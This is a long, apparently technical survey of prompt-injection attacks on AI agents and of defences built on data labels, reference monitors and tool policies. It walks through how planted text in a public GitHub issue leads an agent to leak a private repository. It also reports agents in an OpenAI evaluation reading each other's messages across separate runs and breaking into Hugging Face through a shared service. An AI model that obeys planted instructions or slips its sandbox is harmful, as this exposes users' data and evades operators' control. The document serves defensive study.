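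An outsider who could only view the code and file issues could attack the assistant in two ways. The simpler attack needed no unusual permission. If an issue contained a false error report, the assistant often based its repair on the report even though it did not match the code. A developer still had to accept the repair, but the outsider could hide instructions from people while leaving them visible to the model.

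The second attack got past the list of approved commands because some of those commands could start other programs. The testers used this to take control of the container running the assistant and connect from it to an outside server. The container also had access to cloud storage with copies of other customers' repositories, so text in one public issue could have exposed those customers' code.

The development team had considered the developer's tag, the command list, and the security of the existing cloud systems sufficient. The team regarded the tag as consent to everything the agent then did. The cloud monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service. Li and colleagues describe much the same blind spot for hijacked agents on supercomputers.

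The second product let customers build their own agents, and none of the findings involved planted text. A customer could run any program inside the container, which placed no limits on outgoing connections, held certificates and details of internal services, and kept data between sessions. Customers could run code without going through the model, so labels on the model's context would not have helped, and the remedy is ordinary isolation.

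Eykholt and colleagues recommend sandboxes, access rules that depend on the task, checks on inputs and outputs, and better logs. They do not test label tracking. They cover only two products and give no success rates, so their study can't show how common such faults are, but it is good evidence that internal review does not reliably remove them. The testers ran the first test on an isolated copy of the service. They had the source code, which they say saved time but was not necessary.

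They also reviewed the design of OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. OpenClaw relied mainly on lists of permitted users, tools and contacts. These lists applied at several levels, and the rules for which one prevailed were complicated, so a user could easily write a policy she didn't intend. The main session also ran outside any sandbox by default, with the user's own rights, so planted text could in principle lead the agent to switch off its own protections.

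### Planted text on the public web

Researchers can count planted instructions without knowing whether any agent has obeyed them. Google published such a count in April 2026. It searched Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month, in three stages:

1. A program looked for phrases that often occur in prompt injections.
2. Google's model Gemini judged the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page.
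3. People checked the results.

The later stages were necessary because most of the initial matches came from articles and research about prompt injection.

Much of what remained was not criminal. Some site owners had planted jokes, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. Others tried to add useful context to AI summaries, get assistants to recommend their business, or keep agents away. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists site owners and contributors, as well as adversaries, among those who can embed instructions in a page.

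Google found a small number of instructions meant to steal data and some meant to delete files. Most looked like experiments or pranks, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced techniques researchers published in 2025. But the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

That increase is hard to interpret because Google does not give the underlying count. At that rate, the number would triple in a year ($1.32^4 \approx 3.0$), but three months is a short period to project from. The scan also used an archive of public pages, so it covered only some of the places where agents read. It left out most social media, every page behind a login, and private email, which was the entry point for EchoLeak. An attacker targeting a particular victim has little reason to publish the malicious text on the open web.

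*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for attacking agents in this way. This is evidence of more serious intent but, like Google's count, it does not establish that anyone has suffered a loss.

The clearest case of confirmed harm occurred in July 2026, during internal evaluations that OpenAI ran with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI's agents used a shared software service to read one another's messages across runs that should have been separate, and they broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside attacker directed the agents or planted text for them to read.

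### The GitHub case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) has become the standard example for flow control in products. It demonstrates an attack on agents that use GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The GitHub MCP server is the program that provides GitHub's tools to the agent.

A developer has one public and one private repository, and asks her agent to deal with the open issues in the public one. Ntousakis (2026), in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, traces what happens next:

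1. The agent calls a tool that lists the issues. Anybody with a GitHub account can open an issue there, and one of them contains planted instructions.
2. It lists all the repositories that it can access.
3. It reads a file in each of them, including the private one.
4. It writes private information into a file in the public repository, where everyone can read it.

In Microsoft's version of the case, the agent posts the information as a public comment, which makes no difference to the analysis.

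Every call was within the agent's permissions. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server works with the user's account, so the agent can read whatever the user can. The server had no bug to fix. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports the discoverers' view that the problem lies in the architecture. A developer could prevent the leak by checking each action, but the discoverers suspect that many approve everything in advance. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* identifies the attack as a case of the lethal trifecta: private data, malicious instructions and a way to send the data out.

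Labels on both sources are enough to stop the leak. In the notation used earlier, $U$ and $T$ stand for untrusted and trusted, and $L$ and $H$ for public and secret. The issue has the label $(U, L)$, because a stranger may have written it and everyone may read it. Microsoft labels the private file $(T, H)$. Once the agent has read both, its context has the label

$$(U, L) \sqcup (T, H) = (U, H)$$

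| Call | Label on the result | Label on the context afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the public issue | $(U, L)$ | $(U, L)$ | allowed |
| Read the private file | $(T, H)$ | $(U, H)$ | allowed |
| Post a public comment | – | $(U, H)$ | blocked |

The policy forbids a public post from a context that is both untrusted and secret. An agent that works only on public repositories keeps the label $(U, L)$ and can post freely, since it has no secret to reveal. An agent that works only on private repositories can also finish without asking.

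Giving the agent a credential for only the public repository would also have worked, because the agent could not have read the private file. But the developer would then need a different credential, and probably a separate session, for any task that involves both repositories. With labels, the agent can read both and loses only the ability to publish unsupervised.

The rule also blocks legitimate work. If the developer asks the agent to look up a release date in the private repository and post it in reply to a public question, the context has the same label, $(U, H)$, and the policy blocks the reply. That seems acceptable, since a person ought to decide whether to publish the date. But the policy would also block a harmless thank-you note, which is another instance of label creep.

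Labelling private repositories as trusted looks like the weakest part. A private repository can contain a customer's error report or code copied from a public project. If that text contained planted instructions, the context would still be labelled $(T, H)$ and the policy as Microsoft describes it would not block a public post, so one wrong integrity label would also remove the protection for the secret. Labelling all private content as untrusted would avoid this, but the agent would then need approval for every public post it makes after reading private code.

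Ntousakis built a gateway called SAMOS that stops the attack one step earlier. All tool calls pass through the gateway, which records whether the session has accessed public or confidential sources. After the agent has read the public issues, SAMOS blocks it from opening the private repository. The secret never enters the context, but the agent also can't consult private documentation while it works on a public issue, even if it publishes nothing.

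SAMOS labels tools rather than individual pieces of data, which means less work for developers. But the GitHub tool that reads files handles both public and private repositories, so a single label does not fit it. Ntousakis suggests changing the tool to report which kind it has read, or splitting it in two. He tested SAMOS on this one attack.

### What Microsoft and GitHub have released

By June 2026, Microsoft and GitHub had released several components with which a developer could set up such a policy:

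- The GitHub MCP server can attach labels to its results. The developer has to switch this on. It gives one label to each result as a whole, based on whether the repository is public or private.
- GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has an experimental option that keeps a label for the whole context and checks it before certain calls. It covers only some of the tools in the GitHub MCP server, and no other servers.
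- Microsoft's Agent Framework, a software library for building agents, has a security module based on Fides, including its variables and quarantined model. When a call violates the policy, the module either blocks it or asks a person.
- An open-source gateway adds labels for servers that don't supply their own. For each tool, somebody has to describe the format of the results, write a function that passes labels on, and write or choose a policy.

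Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the Agent Framework module in May. It claims that most agents in production rely on a defensive instruction in the prompt or a manually written list of permitted actions. Microsoft's documentation still describes the module as experimental.

The main gap is that some tools may not label their data fully. A coding agent may use GitHub, a mail server, a web browser and the command line in a single task, and incomplete labels from any one of them leave the agent's labels incomplete. MCP also has no agreed format for labels yet. Microsoft sends them in a general-purpose field that other software can ignore, which keeps them compatible with existing agents but gives no protection to an agent that ignores them. Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a common proposal.

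As a stopgap, Microsoft suggests deriving policies from the short descriptions many tools already have of what they can do, such as only read data or also delete it. For example, a tool that only reads from a closed system could always run, while a destructive one would require review. The tool's supplier writes these descriptions, so this approach assumes the supplier is honest, which Girrens and Wang reject as an assumption.

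The releases also label data more coarsely than the Fides planner did in the experiments. A single label on a whole GitHub issue cannot distinguish the issue's number, which GitHub assigned, from its text, which a stranger wrote. Microsoft expects finer labels to let agents do more.

### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, has published a design that does without labels on individual data. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, gives each task a fixed set of permissions at the start. Certain events, such as reading protected data, then remove some of them for the rest of the task. He calls this a trust ratchet, because permissions can only shrink. His example is an agent that compares a payment company's report with two internal ledgers every night:

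1. When the task starts, the agent receives a credential that lasts ten minutes. It can fetch the report, read the two ledgers, contact the payment company's support desk and send a summary to the finance team.
2. The agent requests the report, which the policy classes as protected. The system holds the report back, removes access to the payment company and its support desk, and waits until every checkpoint has confirmed the change. Only then does the model receive the report.
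3. One ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the account history to a support case. The agent tries to do so, and the software that runs its tools refuses. A separate check on network traffic would refuse a direct connection.
4. The summary goes to the finance team in a fixed format, with a status and totals but no free text.

In the second step, the system removes permissions before releasing the report, because a fast agent could otherwise send the data out before losing permission to do so. The second check, on the network, matters for agents that can run programs, because a program might open a connection without using any of the agent's tools.

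Unlike most of the systems tested on benchmarks, this one gives the user no way to approve an exception during the task. Work that needs a removed permission has to start as a new task, and protected data moved into that task keeps its restrictions unless an authorised step lowers them. This spares users repeated approval requests, but somebody has to foresee what each kind of task will need. That is realistic for a nightly ledger comparison but much less so for a personal assistant.

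Silverlock acknowledges that the design can't prevent a leak through an approved destination that an attacker controls, or through an output format that allows too much. The design is mainly meant to stop data from leaving, so planted text in a ledger could presumably still corrupt the totals. He also regards agents that serve several people with different rights as an unsolved problem, and knows of no widely deployed system that handles the whole path from retrieval to answer. His paper describes an architecture and reports no results from its use.

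### Limits on the addresses an agent may open

Agents that browse the web need a rule for outgoing requests, because a web address can contain a secret, as it did in EchoLeak and the ChatGPT memory case. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) argues against relying on a list of trusted sites, because many trusted sites forward visitors to other addresses and a short list produces so many warnings that users learn to click through them.

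OpenAI instead checks the exact address. A separate program, which has no access to anybody's conversations, records the addresses it finds on the public web. ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if it is in this record. Otherwise, the agent must try another site or the user sees a warning that the link may contain information from their conversation.

This check is a simple form of flow control that needs no labels. If an agent composes an address from a user's private message, that address is very unlikely to be in a record made without access to the message. The check therefore covers the route for leaking data that Rehberger repeatedly reopened, whatever the planted text says.

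The check does not stop an agent from revealing something by its choice between public pages, as in the example of the Leeds and Lyon offices. It also does not restrict what the agent reads. OpenAI states that a page which passes the check may still contain misleading or harmful instructions, and treats the check as one layer among several. A rule that kept agents away from untrusted sites would reduce that exposure, but strangers write most of the public web, so an agent under such a rule could do little of what people want from a browser.

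### Field results

Microsoft, Cloudflare and OpenAI publish no figures on how these controls have performed in use. Ntousakis's test replays a single known attack, and Microsoft's two worked examples illustrate the mechanism but don't measure its effectiveness. The evidence is limited partly because the Microsoft components were still experimental in mid-2026.

A useful field report would give the number of calls the labels blocked, how many of those were attacks, and how often users overrode the block. It would also need to cover leaks the labels missed, which are harder to find because, as Lampson observed, a leak usually leaves no trace for the victim to notice. Operators still have only benchmark figures for judging the drawbacks of flow control in a real product.

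## Expert argument: why model inputs and outputs should count as untrusted

With so few results from the field, the case for flow control rests partly on argument. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the fullest version. An operating system does not rely on the programs it runs to behave well, and the paper wants designers to treat the language model in an agent the same way. Its reasoning comes down to five steps:

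1. Attackers can write some of what an agent reads, such as web pages, documents and tool results.
2. The model cannot reliably separate instructions from data.
3. Whatever the model produces after reading such text may therefore reflect an attacker's choice.
4. Some of that output has effects outside the model. It can open files, run commands, contact other machines or change what the agent remembers.
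5. A component outside the model must therefore check these effects before they happen, and nothing the agent reads may influence the check.

"Untrusted" here means that the system's security does not depend on any assumption about how the model will behave. It doesn't imply hostility.

Few people dispute the first step. The argument depends mostly on the second, and the paper offers the strong form of that step, that persistent attackers will always get through, only as a conjecture. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, try to prove a similar claim. Their theorem covers systems that receive commands and data in a single stream of tokens and distinguish them only by content. They say that for any such system, an attacker can write text that the model has a non-zero probability of treating as a trusted instruction.

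This result is weak because a model that samples its tokens gives almost every possible output some probability, even when nobody attacks it. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how hard the text is to find or how often it works. Bhattarai and Vu also argue that a model cannot identify where text came from, because an attacker can imitate the markers that separate the roles. But an application can reserve markers that outside text cannot produce. The input can then show where a passage came from, though nothing guarantees that the model will act on that information. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues support the second step better than the theorem does.

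The "must" in the last step also needs a premise about stakes. An occasional failure may be acceptable in an agent that sorts recipes, so a well-trained model could be enough protection there. David C suggests that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

However, models that better resist planted text would still need outside checks. The position paper proposes that the same limits hold when a forbidden action results from a model's mistake or from a goal its developers did not intend.

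### The trusted base and the reference monitor

Security engineers call the parts of a system that have to work correctly for its protection to hold the trusted computing base. In the position paper, it contains:

- the operating system of the host machine
- the sandboxes and other mechanisms that isolate the agent
- the security policy
- the reference monitor, which permits or refuses each requested action according to the policy
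- the labels and the software that passes them on and checks them, if the system uses information-flow control.

The model, most tools and everything those tools return are outside the trusted base. An authorised user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can widen what the policy allows.

The reference monitor can be split across several programs, such as a gateway in front of the tools and a proxy for network traffic, provided that together they see every relevant action and the agent cannot bypass them. The paper advises keeping these components small because the model may attack them too. When the mail assistant proposes sending the email requested by the planted instructions, the monitor looks up the recipient and the labels and blocks it. The blocked proposal is not a security violation by the paper's definition, however bad it was.

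The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 show how hard it is to see every action. Their sandboxes restricted direct connections, but they exchanged messages through a shared service, meant to supply software packages, that could also send requests to the internet for them.

Some people conclude from such incidents that a sufficiently capable model will find a hole in any containment. The paper attributes the incident to an incomplete implementation, not a failure of the principle. This is hard to disprove, since any escape can be explained that way afterwards. The argument about repairs is more persuasive. Once engineers know the route, they can write a rule that closes it, and narrowing the permitted actions cannot reopen an older route as long as the rest of the enforcement stays the same. Retraining a model to resist one attack doesn't ensure that it will still resist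 others.

### Where the model's output goes

Like tool calls, a model's text can have effects when an application passes it to other software. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, covers applications that do this without adequate checks. It recommends treating the model like any other user, whose input a careful developer would validate. The table combines OWASP's advice with ordinary security practice.

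| Destination | What can go wrong | Check that belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Web page or chat window | the browser runs the text as a script or fetches an image from an attacker's server | encode the text so that the browser only displays it, and restrict the hosts the page may contact |
| Command line or program | the machine runs an attacker's code | never run the text directly; use a sandbox and review |
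| Database query | the query reads or deletes the wrong data | send values separately from the command, through an account with few rights |
| File path | the application opens a file outside the intended folder | work out the full path and confirm that it is inside the folder |
| Email template | the recipient gets a malicious script or a fraudulent message | encode the text for email and check links |
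| Memory | planted text influences later tasks, or one user's data reaches another | keep the labels, separate users, and let doubtful entries expire |
| Another agent | a false or forged message redirects it | verify the sender, pass on the labels, and check the receiving agent's own calls |

No single filter on the model's output can do all of this, because the same text can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. The surname O'Brien is harmless on a web page, but its apostrophe can end a text value inside a database command. A terminal also needs its own filter, since it acts on control codes that a browser ignores.

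In the DeepSeek case among the eleven attacks, the model wrote out a script from an uploaded file, and the user's browser ran it. Encoding the model's output would have made the browser display the script as plain text instead. Encoding would not have stopped EchoLeak, which needed only an image address, so the page that displays the output also needs a rule about which hosts it may contact. Bhattarai and Vu propose labelling the reply channel, so that a public chat would accept only public material, while a chat for logged-in staff could also accept internal documents. This closes a gap in designs that do not count an answer to the user as an action.

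OWASP recommends parameterised queries for every database operation that involves a model's output. They work well when a developer has written the command and the model only fills in a value, such as a customer's name. They don't help in one of OWASP's examples, in which a user asks a chat assistant to delete all the tables and the model writes the whole query, because the harm comes from the command itself and not from a value inserted into it. A database account without the right to delete tables would prevent the deletion.

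A sandbox limits what generated code can do while the agent tests it, but not after a developer copies it into a product. OWASP warns that such code may contain security weaknesses. It also warns that models sometimes name software packages that do not exist, which can lead developers to download malicious ones. Somebody therefore has to review the code and check that the packages are the right ones.

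OWASP (2025) reports that corrupted memories have changed agents' behaviour long after the original interaction, as the attack on ChatGPT's memory did. Aikido, a security company, lists OWASP's remedies as separating memories, filtering what goes in, recording where each entry came from and removing suspicious ones after a time. Memory can also leak confidential information. Bhattarai and Vu describe a research group whose agent saves one member's preferred crystallography methods in shared notes. When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent's answer reveals an unpublished project. Their rule lets the agent save data only in places where everyone with access is allowed to see that data, and it forbids memories shared between users unless somebody makes an exception. An agent's settings need stricter treatment than its notes. Settings that determine which commands run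 without approval belong to the trusted base, and the agent should not be able to change them.

**Other agents.** OWASP also lists forged messages between agents. Verifying the sender stops a forgery, but a genuine sender may have read planted text. Bhattarai and Vu present this as a paradox about whether agent A should trust C if A trusts B and B trusts C. If it should, an attack on the weakest agent spreads to all of them, and if it shouldn't, agents cannot build on each other's work. Labels that record the sources behind a message let A judge it by those sources without having to trust C as a whole. Software outside the models has to attach the labels, since a compromised agent could misstate them.

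### How far the comparison with SQL injection goes

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a database attack that parameterised queries prevent. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) says he chose the name because both attacks come from mixing trusted and untrusted content. Bhattarai and Vu draw the same parallel and conclude that agents need an architectural boundary like the one databases got.

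David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because a language model does not separate commands from data. A developer who expects an equivalent of the parameterised query may believe a product has solved the problem. David C advises assuming that an attacker who controls the text has direct access to the agent's tools, and limiting those tools with safeguards that do not use a language model. He also recommends logging failed calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine the text. A reference monitor produces this record as a by-product.

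The two views are compatible because they concern different parts of the system. When the Fides planner forwards an email by its stored name, the process closely resembles a parameterised query, in that the command and the text travel separately and the planner never interprets the text. The comparison fails when the task requires understanding the email. A database can store a customer's comment without understanding it, but summarising the comment requires a quarantined model to read it, and that model can still be deceived.

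David C's comparison with SQL injection is less disputed. Developers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites. Better defaults came after a decade of breaches. He fears companies are now repeating this pattern by building language models into most of their applications.

### Two rules of thumb derived from labels

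Few people who connect tools to an agent will write a label policy. Willison's simpler rule is to avoid combining private data, untrusted content and external communication, which he calls the lethal trifecta. He addresses it particularly to people who assemble their own tools. He says the vendor of a single product can usually block the channel an attack used to send data out, but no vendor oversees a combination the user has assembled.

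The rule follows from the labels introduced earlier. Let $\ell(t)$ be the most restrictive label on anything that tool $t$ can return. The worst label that the agent's context can reach is the join over all its tools, and the trifecta is present if

$$\bigsqcup_{t} \ell(t) = (U, H)$$

and at least one tool, or the display of the answer, can send data outside. A label tracker blocks an outgoing message only if the agent has actually read both kinds of material in this run. Willison's rule considers what the agent could read, so it needs no tracking but rules out many harmless runs.

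Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this to other actions. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval. In terms of labels, the rule blocks every consequential action, not just outgoing messages, when the context is labelled $(U, H)$. The labels do not match the rule exactly, because an agent that controls a sensitive system has the second property even if it never reads a secret.

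The next table compares both rules with the first policy of Costa and colleagues, which requires everything that influences a consequential call to be trusted. It assumes the operator classes all four calls as consequential. For the Rule of Two, "blocked" means the agent needs supervision.

| Context | Proposed call | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | First policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(U, H)$ | send a message to an outsider | blocked | blocked | blocked |
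| $(U, H)$ | delete next week's meetings | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| $(U, L)$ | submit a form on a public website | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| $(T, H)$ | send a message to an outsider | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The trifecta rule does not prevent the harm in the second row. A stranger's email could make an assistant delete the user's meetings even if the assistant has no way to send anything. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, accepts that his rule covers only data theft and praises Meta for including changes of state.

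The Rule of Two permits the harm in the third row. One of Meta's examples is a research assistant that has no private data but browses the web, fills in forms and sends many requests to arbitrary addresses. An attacker could plant an instruction that makes it submit false complaints or flood a small website. Willison noticed this gap soon after praising the rule. Writing as simonw in a forum thread, he quotes an addition to his post saying that untrustworthy inputs combined with the power to change state are not safe, even without private data. He adds that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

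None of the three rules catches the error in the last row, where a model that has read only trusted material sends a secret to the wrong person.

Meta's rule also depends on how an operator establishes that a property is absent. In one suggested configuration, Meta's example email assistant reads messages only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, but a friend can forward a stranger's message that contains planted text. Starting a new session is supposed to clear the context, but an agent that loads saved memories may bring untrusted text into the new session. Meta warns that users may approve a request blindly, and says the rule should supplement narrow permissions.

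### Objection: models are becoming more resistant

The best models of 2026 resist most planted text, and developers have begun to rely on that. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Anthropic was confident enough to make auto mode, in which a model assesses the agent's actions, the default in several Claude Code plans.

According to the position paper, defences inside the model can greatly reduce successful attacks but should not be relied on alone, for two reasons. First, requests in ordinary language are ambiguous, so the model may misjudge what the user authorised. Second, the model's behaviour varies between runs, and even a model that always gives the same answer to the same text can give a bad one when an attacker changes the text. Adding a second model as a guard gives limited protection, because attackers have defeated such pairs by preparing a separate attack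 on each model and combining them.

Bhattarai and Vu go further and say that a system that usually follows its policy is not secure. Willison likewise calls a detector that stops 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. That standard is reasonable for a bank's payment system, but too strict as a general rule. If a wrong action does little harm and is easy to reverse, a failure rate of a fraction of a percent may do less harm than strict checks that block useful work. Resistant models also make outside checks less disruptive, since the agent proposes fewer bad calls for the monitor to refuse. Claude Code combines the assessing model with permission rules and an optional sandbox, and the paper cites it as an example of coordinating the two kinds of defence.

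### Objection: some instructions in data are useful

An agent that never followed instructions in the data it reads could not learn to use a new tool from the tool's documentation. Christodorescu and colleagues give a milder example, in which a user asks for a summary of an issue on GitLab, a site for software projects. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and summarises both. Text in the data has changed the agent's task, probably in a way the user welcomes.

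They compare this with web pages, which constantly load scripts written by other people. Browsers allow this but restrict where scripts may come from and what they may access. An agent could likewise follow a newly found instruction only within limits set beforehand. Those limits would let it read a second issue in the same project but not email that issue's contents to a stranger.

But an agent often cannot establish who wrote an instruction, whereas a browser can identify the address a script came from. The owner of a web page has also chosen which scripts to include, while an agent's user gives a vague request precisely because she expects the agent to work out the details. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation might justify a more permissive policy, though a signature proves only who wrote a text, not that following it is safe. For now, the reply to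 this objection is mostly a research plan, with PFI's approval requests and AuthGraph's list of permitted tools as early versions.

### Objection: the policy may miss the user's intent

A reference monitor enforces its policy even if the policy is bad. Suppose a user asks a browser agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is finished. Christodorescu and colleagues derive a narrow policy from this request that lets the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but access nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session.

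The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires different permissions. By now the context contains text from the issue, which a stranger may have written. If a program derives the new policy from the whole conversation, that text can influence the policy. Clearing the context first prevents this, but the agent loses its record of what it has done. AuthGraph's planner avoids the problem by working only from the user's request and a list of tools, though a short request may not contain enough information.

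According to the position paper, a translation is correct if the request and the formal policy agree on every permission decision in every state the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because requests are ambiguous and words such as "sensitive" have no fixed meaning until somebody defines them. If a language model writes the policy, the trusted base again includes an unpredictable component.

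Bhattarai and Vu take this objection more seriously than any other they consider. They answer that their design enforces only policies that people have specified, and they accept that cautious policies will sometimes block legitimate work. They aim for fewer than 5% wrongful blocks and a loss of less than 10% in completed tasks. These targets are ambitious compared with the losses measured for Fides and SPA.

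This seems to be the most damaging objection, because a guarantee against forbidden actions is of little use if the policy forbids the wrong ones. A written policy can still be wrong, but people can at least examine it before the agent has read anything, whereas a model judges a particular call after an attacker has had a chance to influence it. However, a mistake in the policy affects every run until somebody finds it.

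### Objection: trust has degrees

If the only labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", a colleague's authenticated email gets the same "untrusted" label as an anonymous comment on a website. The position paper also concedes that cautious labelling soon puts every label on everything. For finer measurement, it suggests recording how much information an output carries about each source, removing or altering an input to see how the agent's likely actions change, or tracing influence through the model's internal workings. GIF is an early attempt to measure such influence.

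Even with finer labels, the monitor must still allow or refuse each call, so somebody has to choose a threshold, and attackers will look for sources just above it. Distinguishing cases by what the text can do may be more useful. Fides already treats a yes-or-no answer more leniently than free text, and SPA sets a required level of trust for each tool.

Using one scale for both trust and confidentiality can make matters worse. Bhattarai and Vu, for example, rank labels from untrusted through internal to confidential. Their scale has no place for a patient's complaint to a hospital, which is both untrusted and confidential. Labelling it confidential hides the fact that a stranger wrote it, while labelling it untrusted allows it to be released to the public.

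### What a check on actions cannot establish

A message can comply with every rule and still be wrong, as the false report to the manager showed. Bhattarai and Vu therefore distinguish the security of authorisation from safety in general, and accept that planted text may lead their system to make unsafe suggestions even if it cannot cause forbidden actions. OWASP similarly distinguishes improper output handling from overreliance, which means trusting a model's accuracy too much. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answers among the problems its rule does not solve.

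Bhattarai and Vu describe how a speculation in one document can become a fact in a summary, an assumption in an analysis and finally a premise in a recommendation. They call this provenance laundering. A label can follow the text through all these steps, but it records who could have written the text, not how sure the writer was.

They nevertheless claim that their design preserves the integrity of scientific conclusions, because untrusted inputs cannot directly affect them. This claim is hard to reconcile with the design. The component that reads outside documents also analyses them and proposes actions, whereas the Fides planner receives only names that stand in for such text. A fraudulent paper could therefore distort a literature review without causing any forbidden action. The design does keep a log of sources that a reader can go back and check.

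Ordinary errors accumulate as well. Bhattarai and Vu give the example of a chain of agents that are each 94.3% accurate. If the errors are independent and any one of them makes the final result wrong, a chain of ten agents produces a correct result with probability $0.943^{10} \approx 0.56$, even though a reference monitor could properly approve every step.
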